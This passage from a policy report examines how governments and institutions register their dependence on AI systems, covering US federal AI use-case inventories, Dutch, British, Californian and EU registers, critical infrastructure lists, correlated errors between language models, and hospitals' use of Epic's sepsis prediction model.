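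The right substitute also differed between the two episodes. In June a user could have moved to an older Anthropic model, because the government had targeted only the newest two. In February that would not have helped a federal agency, because the order covered the whole company. An inventory entry should therefore name the developer as well as the model and version.

Commercial disputes can have the same effect. *OpenAI Cuts Off Cursor's Model Access After SpaceX Acquisition* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI ended direct access to its models for Cursor, a coding tool, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the company that makes it. An institution that used OpenAI's models through Cursor was exposed to that decision even without a contract with OpenAI.

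An institution can run a similar test on a small scale. It picks one foundation model and gives staff a day to list every function that uses it. Then, at a quiet time and with fallbacks ready, the IT department blocks the model for an hour and counts the functions that stop. If staff listed 14 functions and 20 stopped, including all 14, the list covered 70% of the dependencies the test found. The true coverage is probably lower, because the test will miss tasks that nobody performs during that hour, such as month-end reports. The test also shows whether the fallbacks work.

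### The same error in many places

From 17 March to 6 April 2022, Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong credit scores for some applicants. The company blamed a coding mistake on an old server that it was planning to replace. Some inputs to the scores were wrong, such as the number of recent credit enquiries. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had their score change by 25 points or more. The Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had sent wrong scores for millions of consumers.

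Each lender had good reason to trust the scores because it could compare years of them with borrowers' later behavior. But those comparisons were evidence about the formula, and the mistake was in the data that Equifax's server fed into it. Consulting another lender would not have helped either if both used Equifax.

A lender that bought scores from more than one bureau had a better chance of noticing a problem with one bureau's scores. US mortgage lenders usually get scores from all three major bureaus, so they could track how often Equifax's score differs from the others by at least 25 points. Suppose the scores normally differ this much for 20% of applicants, and one day the figure rises to 26%. With 1,000 applicants a day, random variation would rarely move the figure by more than about 2.5 percentage points, so the lender could spot the change within a day.

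Comparing different suppliers works less well when the suppliers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time.

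Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Part of this agreement occurs because some test questions have wrong answers in the key, and good models will agree with each other on those. Exam questions also differ from credit memos and fraud checks, and both studies tested models older than those now in use. So the 60% figure shouldn't be applied directly to a bank's systems. But the studies do make it unsafe to assume that models from two companies fail independently.

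The difference matters when an institution uses a second model to check the first. Suppose each model is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among three possible wrong answers, they will agree on a wrong answer in about 0.08% of cases, so the check will miss fewer than 2% of the first model's errors. Suppose instead that both models tend to fail on the same hard cases. If the second is wrong in 40% of the cases the first gets wrong, and they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong answer in 1.2% of cases, and the check will miss 24% of the first model's errors.

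Before an institution relies on one model to check another, it can measure how often they make the same errors. For example, it can give both models the same 600 cases with known answers. If each is wrong on 30, they should share only one or two errors by chance (30 × 30 ÷ 600 = 1.5). If they share 12, the second model is a poor check on the first, and a simple rule or a person who has not seen the first model's answer may catch more.

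## Government registers of AI use

Several governments publish lists of the AI systems their agencies use. How well such a register works depends on whether it lists the systems in use, whether officials rank the entries sensibly, whether anyone checks what agencies report, and whether anything changes or stops as a result. The United States has the largest of these registers and the most evidence on all four points.

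### What US agencies have to list

Each US federal agency must list its current and planned uses of AI and make the list public. A presidential order created this requirement in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the detailed rules. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), agencies must update their lists at least once a year. Each entry describes a use, such as helping to review breast exams, rather than a model or product.

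The register has large gaps by design. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, and intelligence agencies are exempt. Other agencies leave out most research and AI that is part of a national security system. The Defense Department must still apply OMB's safeguards to its riskiest AI outside national security systems, but without a list, outsiders cannot tell which systems those are. OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a tool like Wells Fargo's mortgage calculator would probably not appear in the register.

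OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets lighter reporting requirements for ordinary commercial software. An agency can certify in bulk that it uses AI for any of 20 common tasks, including drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and managing cybersecurity. A use needs its own entry only if it is high-impact (defined below).

Listing a product only once spares agencies many trivial entries, but it hides how much work depends on that product. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an OMB official said more than three quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may appear as a single entry in an agency's inventory.

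Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 entries that used Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that used Anthropic's Claude. Such a list would have helped agencies when the president ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products. But 25 is a minimum for Claude, because agencies reported some uses in bulk and the list had no Defense Department entries.

### How much of the growth is better reporting

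The register grew 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to Government Executive. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a higher 2024 total of about 2,133, which puts the growth at 69%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were pilots or still in development, and about another 9% had been retired.

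A change in reporting can look like a change in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that the main cause was new reporting rules, which brought in research uses it had previously left out. NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 uses added since the higher 2024 total, or 28%. Reported uses across the rest of the government still grew by about 51%.

The Energy Department added another 261, for reasons that are less clear. Its total had fallen from 178 in 2023 to 79 in 2024, according to GAO, before rising to 340. Actual use is unlikely to have changed that much. If most of Energy's increase also came from changes in reporting, such changes explain roughly 45% of the government's growth. Bulk certification lowered the count, because agencies no longer had to list some common uses one by one. The register is therefore good evidence that federal use of AI grew,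 but it is a poor measure of how fast.

### Missing entries

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared large civilian agencies' lists of AI uses with the reporting rules. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses, but only five gave comprehensive information on every use they listed. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

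Like the quality checks on the EU's supplier registers, this check mainly tested how well agencies filled in the form, so it could not show how many systems were missing. Finding missing systems requires a second source of information, which auditors had in two departments.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found 66 AI uses that the department had initially left out of its mandatory reporting, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* adds that the 66 were on the department's internal list, so staff knew about them. Biometric Update reports that the department had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data it reported.

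According to MeriTalk, the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no list of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, although it had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021. It posted its first public list in March 2026, two months late, with seven uses. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency also had an unpublished 2024 list of 21 uses. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 all 21 had been retired or paused, or had never launched.

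The new list was incomplete too. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general found that it left out a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB tells agencies to list pilots and to include a use when in doubt.

### What counts as high-impact

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or certain other interests such as critical infrastructure. It presumes that 15 categories of use meet this test, including diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud against government programmes. An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact, but an official has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

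Once a system has the label, the agency must test it before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The agency must also offer people an appeal where appropriate and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. This review resembles a bank's independent validation, but OMB does not ask whether the reviewer gains from the system's approval.

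The chief AI officer can waive any of these duties in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt out where possible. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

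### Whether the ranking makes sense

Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact in 2025, about 12% of the total. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, or 59% of its own list, compared with 7% across the rest of the government. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so its share should be high, but the Department of Health and Human Services listed more uses than any other agency and labelled very few of them high-impact.

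Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. For more than half of the 32, agencies said they dropped the label because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including systems that sort threats reported to FBI field offices.

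The phrase "principal basis" led to contradictory ratings. ICE treated a use as not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled similar uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the only basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

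Agencies also decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). SBA managers also considered their unlisted fraud pilot not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. Their inspector general disagreed.

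The Energy Department's decision to remove the label from two general Copilot tools seems reasonable if staff used them for office work. But outsiders usually can't tell whether an agency downgraded a tool for good reason or for convenience. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many minor tools.

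An agency could instead measure how much an AI system's output changes officials' decisions. Suppose officials deny 90 of 100 flagged claims when they can see a fraud score, and other officials deny 40 of the same claims without seeing it. The score then accounts for about 50 of the denials, and it would be hard to defend calling it a minor input, even if a person signs every denial letter.

### What the form doesn't ask

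OMB reviews what agencies submit, but mainly against a list of required fields. For a high-impact system in full operation, the form has nine extra questions about risk, and most are multiple choice. The benefits office from earlier sections, which suspends payments on a supplier's fraud score, could fill in much of it without knowing how often the score is wrong:

| Question on the form | Answer that completes the field | Answer that would help someone decide |
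|---|---|---|
| Has the agency tested the system before launch? | Yes | On 600 past claims, 12% of those flagged were legitimate |
| Has anyone reviewed it independently? | Yes | The reviewer asked for a higher threshold, and the office adopted it |
| Is there a process to monitor harm? | Yes | Last quarter 40 people appealed and 15 won |
| Can people appeal? | Yes | The average appeal takes 11 days, and payments continue meanwhile |

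The figures in the last column are invented. Real entries tend to look like the middle column. EconoTimes describes the DHS entry for Mobile Fortify, an app immigration agents use to check a person's identity from a photograph. The entry lists monitoring as sufficient but gives no results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to another part of the department. That part may have tested them, but the entry doesn't show whether it did. These gaps are compatible with GAO's earlier finding that the department's January list contained the required information.

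Many agencies submitted incomplete entries. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk information. Other entries were too vague to be useful. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text".

Checks that go beyond the form agencies fill in are rarer and more informative. In September 2026 the Treasury's tax inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service was inconsistent in tracking its data-quality checks on high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Outsiders could not have learned this from the public list.

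### The April 2026 deadline

OMB has not published a count of the high-impact uses that met the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies and compared their answers with their updated lists:

| Agency | What the updated list showed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | All nine risk fields filled in for 90 uses in operation; four others retired or moved back to development |
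| Labor | One high-impact use, which the department said met every requirement |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with no independent review yet |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One high-impact use in operation, with some requirements unmet; another use relabelled as not high-impact |
| State | Two high-impact uses with no information on appeals; a third retired |
| Energy | Both high-impact uses in operation relabelled as not high-impact |
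| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No update |

By the agencies' own account, about 91 uses appear to have complied, 90 of them in one department. These self-reports deserve some caution, because NASA told FedScoop that its one system had the proper safeguards, but its list showed that the independent review was incomplete.

The rule had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses from its list. But agencies could also avoid the duties by relabelling a system in the inventory or calling it a pilot, which takes less work than testing it. Agencies almost never used waivers, the official exemption. FedScoop found one, for a document-search tool that did not need it because it was not labelled high-impact.

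DHS updated its list in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version. ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which had been used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. It had also retired a tool for screening job applications. The department did not explain these decisions, but if the deadline prompted them, they are the best evidence that the register can lead an agency to stop using a tool.

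Other changes removed information. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the answers about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a travellers' identity app without giving a reason and deleted the risk answers it had filled in. The new list also showed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been live since June 2025, although the previous version had listed it as in development.

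### The Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal over false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud helped bring down a previous government. The register covers simple algorithms as well as AI. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies what AI they used. Seventy of them reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the public register, and for more than half, the organisations using them had not assessed the risks.

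The share is low partly because publication was not yet a legal duty and some of the 433 were experiments. The auditor's count relied on a questionnaire, so it missed anything respondents did not know about. It is still the clearest measurement of any government register's coverage, and it took little more than sending that questionnaire from a body that agencies had reason to answer.

The Court of Audit had gone further in 2022, when it examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that six failed basic requirements. Like the European Central Bank's inspections, that audit looked at the systems themselves rather than descriptions of them.

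Britain asks for fewer but more detailed records. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Each record describes how the tool works, what data it uses and what role people play. The standard has been mandatory for central departments since February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, although a 2023 National Audit Office survey of government bodies had counted 74 AI uses in operation. The two counts cover different organisations and tools, so the 33 records are not a share of the 74 uses, and departments have published more records since. A good record is useful to someone who already knows about the tool, but it does not help anyone find tools that have no record.

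### California's empty list

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use. In 2025 the department reported that there were none, after asking nearly 200 state bodies.

The news site CalMatters pointed to systems that seemed to qualify. The prison service used scores that predict whether people will reoffend. The unemployment agency had used a supplier's fraud scores during the pandemic, when it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims. The state's legislative analyst later reported that about 600,000 of those were legitimate.

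California's list was probably empty because each agency interpreted the law for itself and the department relied on the answers. An official told CalMatters that the department knew only what agencies reported to it. Reporting a high-risk system also brought an agency extra scrutiny and no benefit. The law's definition does not explain the empty list, because it covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with significant effects, which is broader than the federal "principal basis" test. A better definition will therefore not fix a register if nobody questions a reply of "none". The department could have asked each body that used automated scores in 2020 what had replaced them.

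### The EU's database

The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must register them, and public authorities must register their use of them. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it to 2 December 2027, so there are no results yet.

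A supplier can decide that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment, unless the system profiles individuals. The supplier must still register an exempted system. The European Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it. The requirement is useful because a regulator can search the exemptions for doubtful ones, which California could not do because its list was empty.

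The database will still have gaps for anyone tracing dependencies. Private companies do not have to register their use of a system, so a credit-scoring system may appear once, under its supplier, without a list of the banks that rely on it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see. Safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water, are registered nationally instead.

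### Registers that inform decisions

A register influences decisions when an entry triggers some action. Of these registers, the American one has the clearest trigger, a date after which an agency must comply or switch the system off. It also gave officials the strongest reason to relabel systems, because an agency's duties depend on a label it chooses. Entries in the British and Dutch registers trigger less, so officials have less to evade, but a bad entry also has fewer consequences.

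OMB could keep the deadline and make evasion harder by requiring agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade, leave the old answers visible, and have someone outside the programme approve the change. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that a system's entry "gets thinner" when DHS decides that the system is less risky. OMB also lets agencies remove identification numbers from their public lists, which makes it harder to follow a system from year to year, though keeping the numbers would take almost no effort.

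Publication alone has some value. Brookings found the contradictory ratings, and FedScoop found the deleted safeguards, because earlier or parallel versions were public. But this scrutiny depends on a few interested people with time to compare spreadsheets, and it can make agencies more guarded. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025, though a change in the form may explain the difference.

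Outsiders can routinely check a register against other public records. For example, federal contract documents from January 2026 showed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir for an SBA fraud-prevention pilot, which appears to be the fraud pilot missing from the SBA's list. Anyone who had searched the contracts for words like "fraud" and "pilot" and compared the results with the list in March could have asked about the omission six months before the inspector general reported.

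## Choosing which services and institutions to cover

A government register can begin with a list of agencies, but the builders of a register that also covers hospitals, utilities and private companies have no such list and must decide what counts as essential. They can list important institutions and facilities, or start with the services people cannot do without and trace what each one needs. The United States tried the first approach on a large scale.

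### The National Asset Database

In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) picked 160 sites where an attack could kill many people or badly damage the economy. Under pressure from Congress, it expanded the list to 1,849 later that year and then asked the states for more. By January 2006 its National Asset Database held 77,069 entries.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) made the list notorious. The entries included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, Amish Country Popcorn, a bean festival and a parade of mules. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state, while California had 3,212 and Vermont had 70. New York, which has the country's largest financial centre, had 2% of the banking entries.

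DHS caused much of this itself. It kept its criteria general and encouraged states to submit anything they thought important. It also didn't say what one entry should represent, so California listed the San Francisco area's whole rail system as one entry, while New York listed 739 subway stations. The database had no way to record a system as a system. It also had gaps, such as Florida's schools, which the state left out even though they serve as shelters in natural disasters.

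DHS replied that the database was an inventory from which staff could draw priority lists, and that critics had mistaken it for a list of critical sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* adds that DHS kept a separate list of about 2,200 assets it did consider critical. Listing everything before ranking it is reasonable in principle, and a bank does the same with its minor models, but a long list is useful only if each entry has the facts needed to sort it. For 43% of the assets, states had not said whether the asset was nationally significant, and the records that contractors checked lacked about seven fields on average. In 2005 managers of federal security grants made little use of the database, partly because they did not trust it.

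### Later audits of the priority list

A 2007 law required DHS to improve the quality of the database and to keep a separate, classified list of the systems and assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the country. From 2009, DHS chose entries for this list by four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and harm to national security. DHS later made exceptions for some sectors. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) found that the exceptions could make sectors harder to compare, and that DHS had never validated its method.

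DHS also struggled to use the list. It carried out 2,195 security surveys of important sites between 2009 and 2011, but auditors could match only 135 of them to the priority list, with another 106 as possible matches, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. That is 11% even counting the possible matches, though the true share may have been higher because the two databases described sites inconsistently. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) recommended that DHS fix the mismatch. Until it did, DHS could not tell whether it was surveying its highest-ranked sites. Using the same identification number for each site in both databases would have prevented the problem.

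By May 2021 the priority list had shrunk to 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that the responsible agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and others who dealt with the list still considered its results "of little use". Some states had stopped nominating assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), several told auditors they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

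### Lists of functions and organisations

In 2019 CISA started from functions instead, publishing a list of 55 "national critical functions" grouped under connect, distribute, manage and supply. Planners using such a list look at what keeps each function going, and can reduce risk by adding alternatives as well as by protecting sites. However, most of the people in government and industry whom GAO interviewed had not been involved, had not heard of the functions or did not understand their purpose. A list of functions achieves little unless some organisation has a duty relating to each one.

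Federal policy has since moved back towards listing specific organisations and systems. A 2024 presidential memorandum told CISA to identify "Systemically Important Entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading national harm. More recently, acting director Nick Andersen said CISA would concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. In 2025 the Trump administration began to move much of this work to the states. Without common definitions, the states could easily repeat the mismatched lists of 2004.

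Andersen also rejected calls to class AI as critical infrastructure, arguing that AI is a capability that depends on infrastructure such as data centres. That distinction may be sensible for deciding what to guard, but it does not help identify dependencies, because a hospital can depend on an AI system however that system is classed.

### Britain's limit on interruptions

British financial regulators start from services and make each firm responsible for the ones it provides. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an important business service as one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to a firm's clients or threaten the financial system. The firm must set an impact tolerance for each of these services, which is the longest disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to identify what each service needs and test whether they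 could stay within its impact tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption.

The method has a practical advantage over the American one. Few people can estimate how many deaths or how much economic damage the loss of a facility would cause, but the staff who run a service usually have some idea how long customers can manage without it. The definition also covers services that others perform for the firm, so a firm cannot exclude a service by outsourcing it.

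In 2024 the FCA noted that firms had set widely varying tolerances and criticised some for excluding services that customers could get from a competitor, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024). That exclusion assumes that the competitor has room for new customers and does not rely on the same supplier. In 2026 the FCA reported good progress but acknowledged that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier.

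A time limit is also a poor measure for a service that keeps running but gives wrong answers, as Wells Fargo's mortgage tool did for years. The FCA lets firms add other measures to the time limit, and a useful one for AI would be the number of people who could receive a wrong result before anyone noticed. Suppose a tool makes 400 decisions a day, gets 2% of them wrong, and staff check a sample every 30 days. About 240 people could receive a wrong decision between checks. If the limit is 50 people, staff have to check about every six days.

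### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence outside finance on reliance on AI. The most closely studied case is a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the model was proprietary, which limited outside scrutiny.

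In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a sepsis model on their own hospital's patients, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 people in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it sent alerts in 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). These figures imply that the model sent alerts in about 6,900 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis.

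The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, which they called substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The model also identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

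In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis of its tool was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The tool's first version also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by relying on the doctor's suspicion. A hospital assessing such a tool therefore has to ask what the supplier counted as a correct prediction and whether the predictions came early enough to change treatment.

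*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests of the first version, so that version's accuracy depended heavily on the hospital.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different technique and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals tune it on their own past patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Some of the researchers had worked on the 2021 study.

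| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the alert level catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Organisations using it in August 2025 | More than 100 | 95, with 731 hospitals |

The second version is clearly better. Its AUC matches or exceeds the 0.83–0.86 that Epic reported, except at the University of Michigan, where it was 0.82. Most alerts are still false. The four health systems needed very different alert levels to catch 60% of cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

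The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using the scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). The study was not designed to show whether the alerts reduce deaths.

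More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after the second came out, so an inventory entry that reads "Epic sepsis model" could describe either version.

### How many hospitals test their models

The US government's health-technology office, ONC, published the results of a 2024 survey of hospitals in 2025. Of the 2,080 hospitals that answered the question, 71% used predictive AI within their patient-record software, up from 66% a year earlier. Among the hospitals that used it:

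| | Tested at least some models | Tested all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |

Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias. If the person best informed about a hospital's technology cannot answer these questions, the hospital is unlikely to have a good inventory.

These figures look much better than those in an earlier study of the 2023 survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the study found 61% of hospitals using such models tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. In ONC's own 2023 figures, 80% tested at least some models for accuracy and 63% tested all or most, so the earlier study seems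 to have used something close to the all-or-most measure. By that measure, accuracy testing rose eight percentage points in a year and bias testing rose 13.

The survey does not show how good the tests were. A hospital that checked the sepsis model once against billing codes could have answered yes. The answers were also self-reported, and about half of the invited hospitals did not reply.

Hospitals depend heavily on a few sources for predictive AI. ONC found that 80% of hospitals using it got some of it from the company that supplies their patient records software. Among customers of the largest records supplier, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Only 37% of independent hospitals used it, so a register that covered only AI users would leave out many small hospitals that may be a region's best fallback.

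Hospitals are adopting newer AI too. In 2024, 31.5% used generative AI built into their patient records, and a further 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. These figures are two years old, and the American Hospital Association (2026) asks about AI again in this year's survey form.

### Power, water and telecoms

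Information about utilities often describes whole sectors. For example, GAO has reviewed the AI risk assessments that federal agencies prepared for critical infrastructure sectors. A sector assessment can describe typical uses and risks, but only the operator can say whether a town's water supply depends on a particular AI system.

Mandatory reports may not fill the gap. A 2022 US law requires CISA to collect reports of cyber incidents from critical infrastructure organisations, but DHS was still seeking comments on the proposed rule in February 2026. A demand forecast that went wrong without any intrusion would probably not appear in these reports.

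A register's builders would have to ask operators about each use separately, because one company's uses can differ in how quickly they cause harm. Suppose a water company uses AI to adjust its pumps, forecast the next day's demand and choose which pipes to inspect. A bad pump setting could cut off water to homes within minutes. Staff would notice a bad forecast the next day. Poor inspection choices might go unnoticed for years, until neglected pipes began to burst. Selecting uses by a time limit on interruptions would make the pumps the priority and might miss the pipe inspections.

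### From emergency care to the AI behind it

Take an invented region with three hospitals of equal size. The service is urgent hospital treatment for anyone in the region, day or night. Among other things, it needs triage (deciding who must be seen first), enough staff, and drugs. Officials ask the people responsible for each of these which AI systems they use and how they would manage without them:

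| Need | AI system | Without the system | Time until patients could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sepsis score from the records supplier, in all three hospitals | Nurses screen every patient by hand | Hours, if too few nurses are on duty |
| Staffing | Forecast of arrivals that sets nurses' shifts, from the same supplier | Managers reuse last month's rota | About a week |
| Drug supply | A wholesaler's ordering software, which serves all three hospitals | The wholesaler takes orders by phone, at 60% of normal volume | About 12 days |

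If officials had started from a list of hospitals, they would probably have missed the wholesaler, which is not a hospital and may be a small company.

The 12 days come from the hospitals' stocks, which hold enough drugs for five days. With deliveries at 60% of normal, the hospitals use 40% of a day's supply from stock each day, so the stock lasts 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 days. If the wholesaler can restore its software in nine days, the hospitals won't run out. But if phone orders reach only 30% of normal volume, the stock lasts about seven days and the hospitals run out before then. The wholesaler will know what share of normal orders it can handle by phone only if it has tried.

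An error could be worse than a stoppage. If the software under-ordered one antibiotic by 20%, deliveries would continue and the stock would last 25 days. Then all three hospitals would run short at about the same time, so none could lend to the others.

The sepsis score looks like a minor aid if nurses already screen every patient, but it becomes essential if a hospital has cut back on that screening because it has the score. Cutting back would be risky in an emergency department, because the score is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. Returning to nurse screening also requires enough nurses, and the forecast that sets their shifts comes from the same supplier. One outage could therefore remove both the score and the forecast needed to plan the extra staff to replace it.

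Officials also cannot assume that neighbouring hospitals would cope. If three hospitals each normally run at 80% of capacity and one has to close, the other two have room for only half of its patients. If the cause is records software that all three share, the other two may have no room at all.

A trace like this could continue indefinitely, through the hospital's electricity, the power company's software and that software's suppliers. Officials can stop following a branch when the service could run without the item for longer than it would take to replace it. By that rule, the wholesaler's software needs only a short entry if phone orders could reach 60% of normal volume, but a full investigation if they could reach only 30%. Officials can then check each hospital's own inventory for systems used in emergency care that the trace missed.

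## Building a register across society

Officials can trace the AI behind one region's emergency care by questioning the people who run the service. Doing this for every essential service in a country would take years, and the first answers would be out of date before the last ones came in. With a register, institutions report the same few facts in the same form, and the authority that runs it can search them all at once.

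Two published proposals cover part of what such a register would need. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for a simple process to register basic information about large models, because the public could not see who might be responsible for their risks. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out a fuller design, in which developers would register their most capable models before release, report facts such as size, training data and test results, and review each entry twice a year.

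Both proposals would list models, so an official could look up who built a model but not which hospitals depend heavily on it. A register of AI dependencies has to list uses, and each entry can link to a model record of the kind McKernon and colleagues describe.

### Who must report

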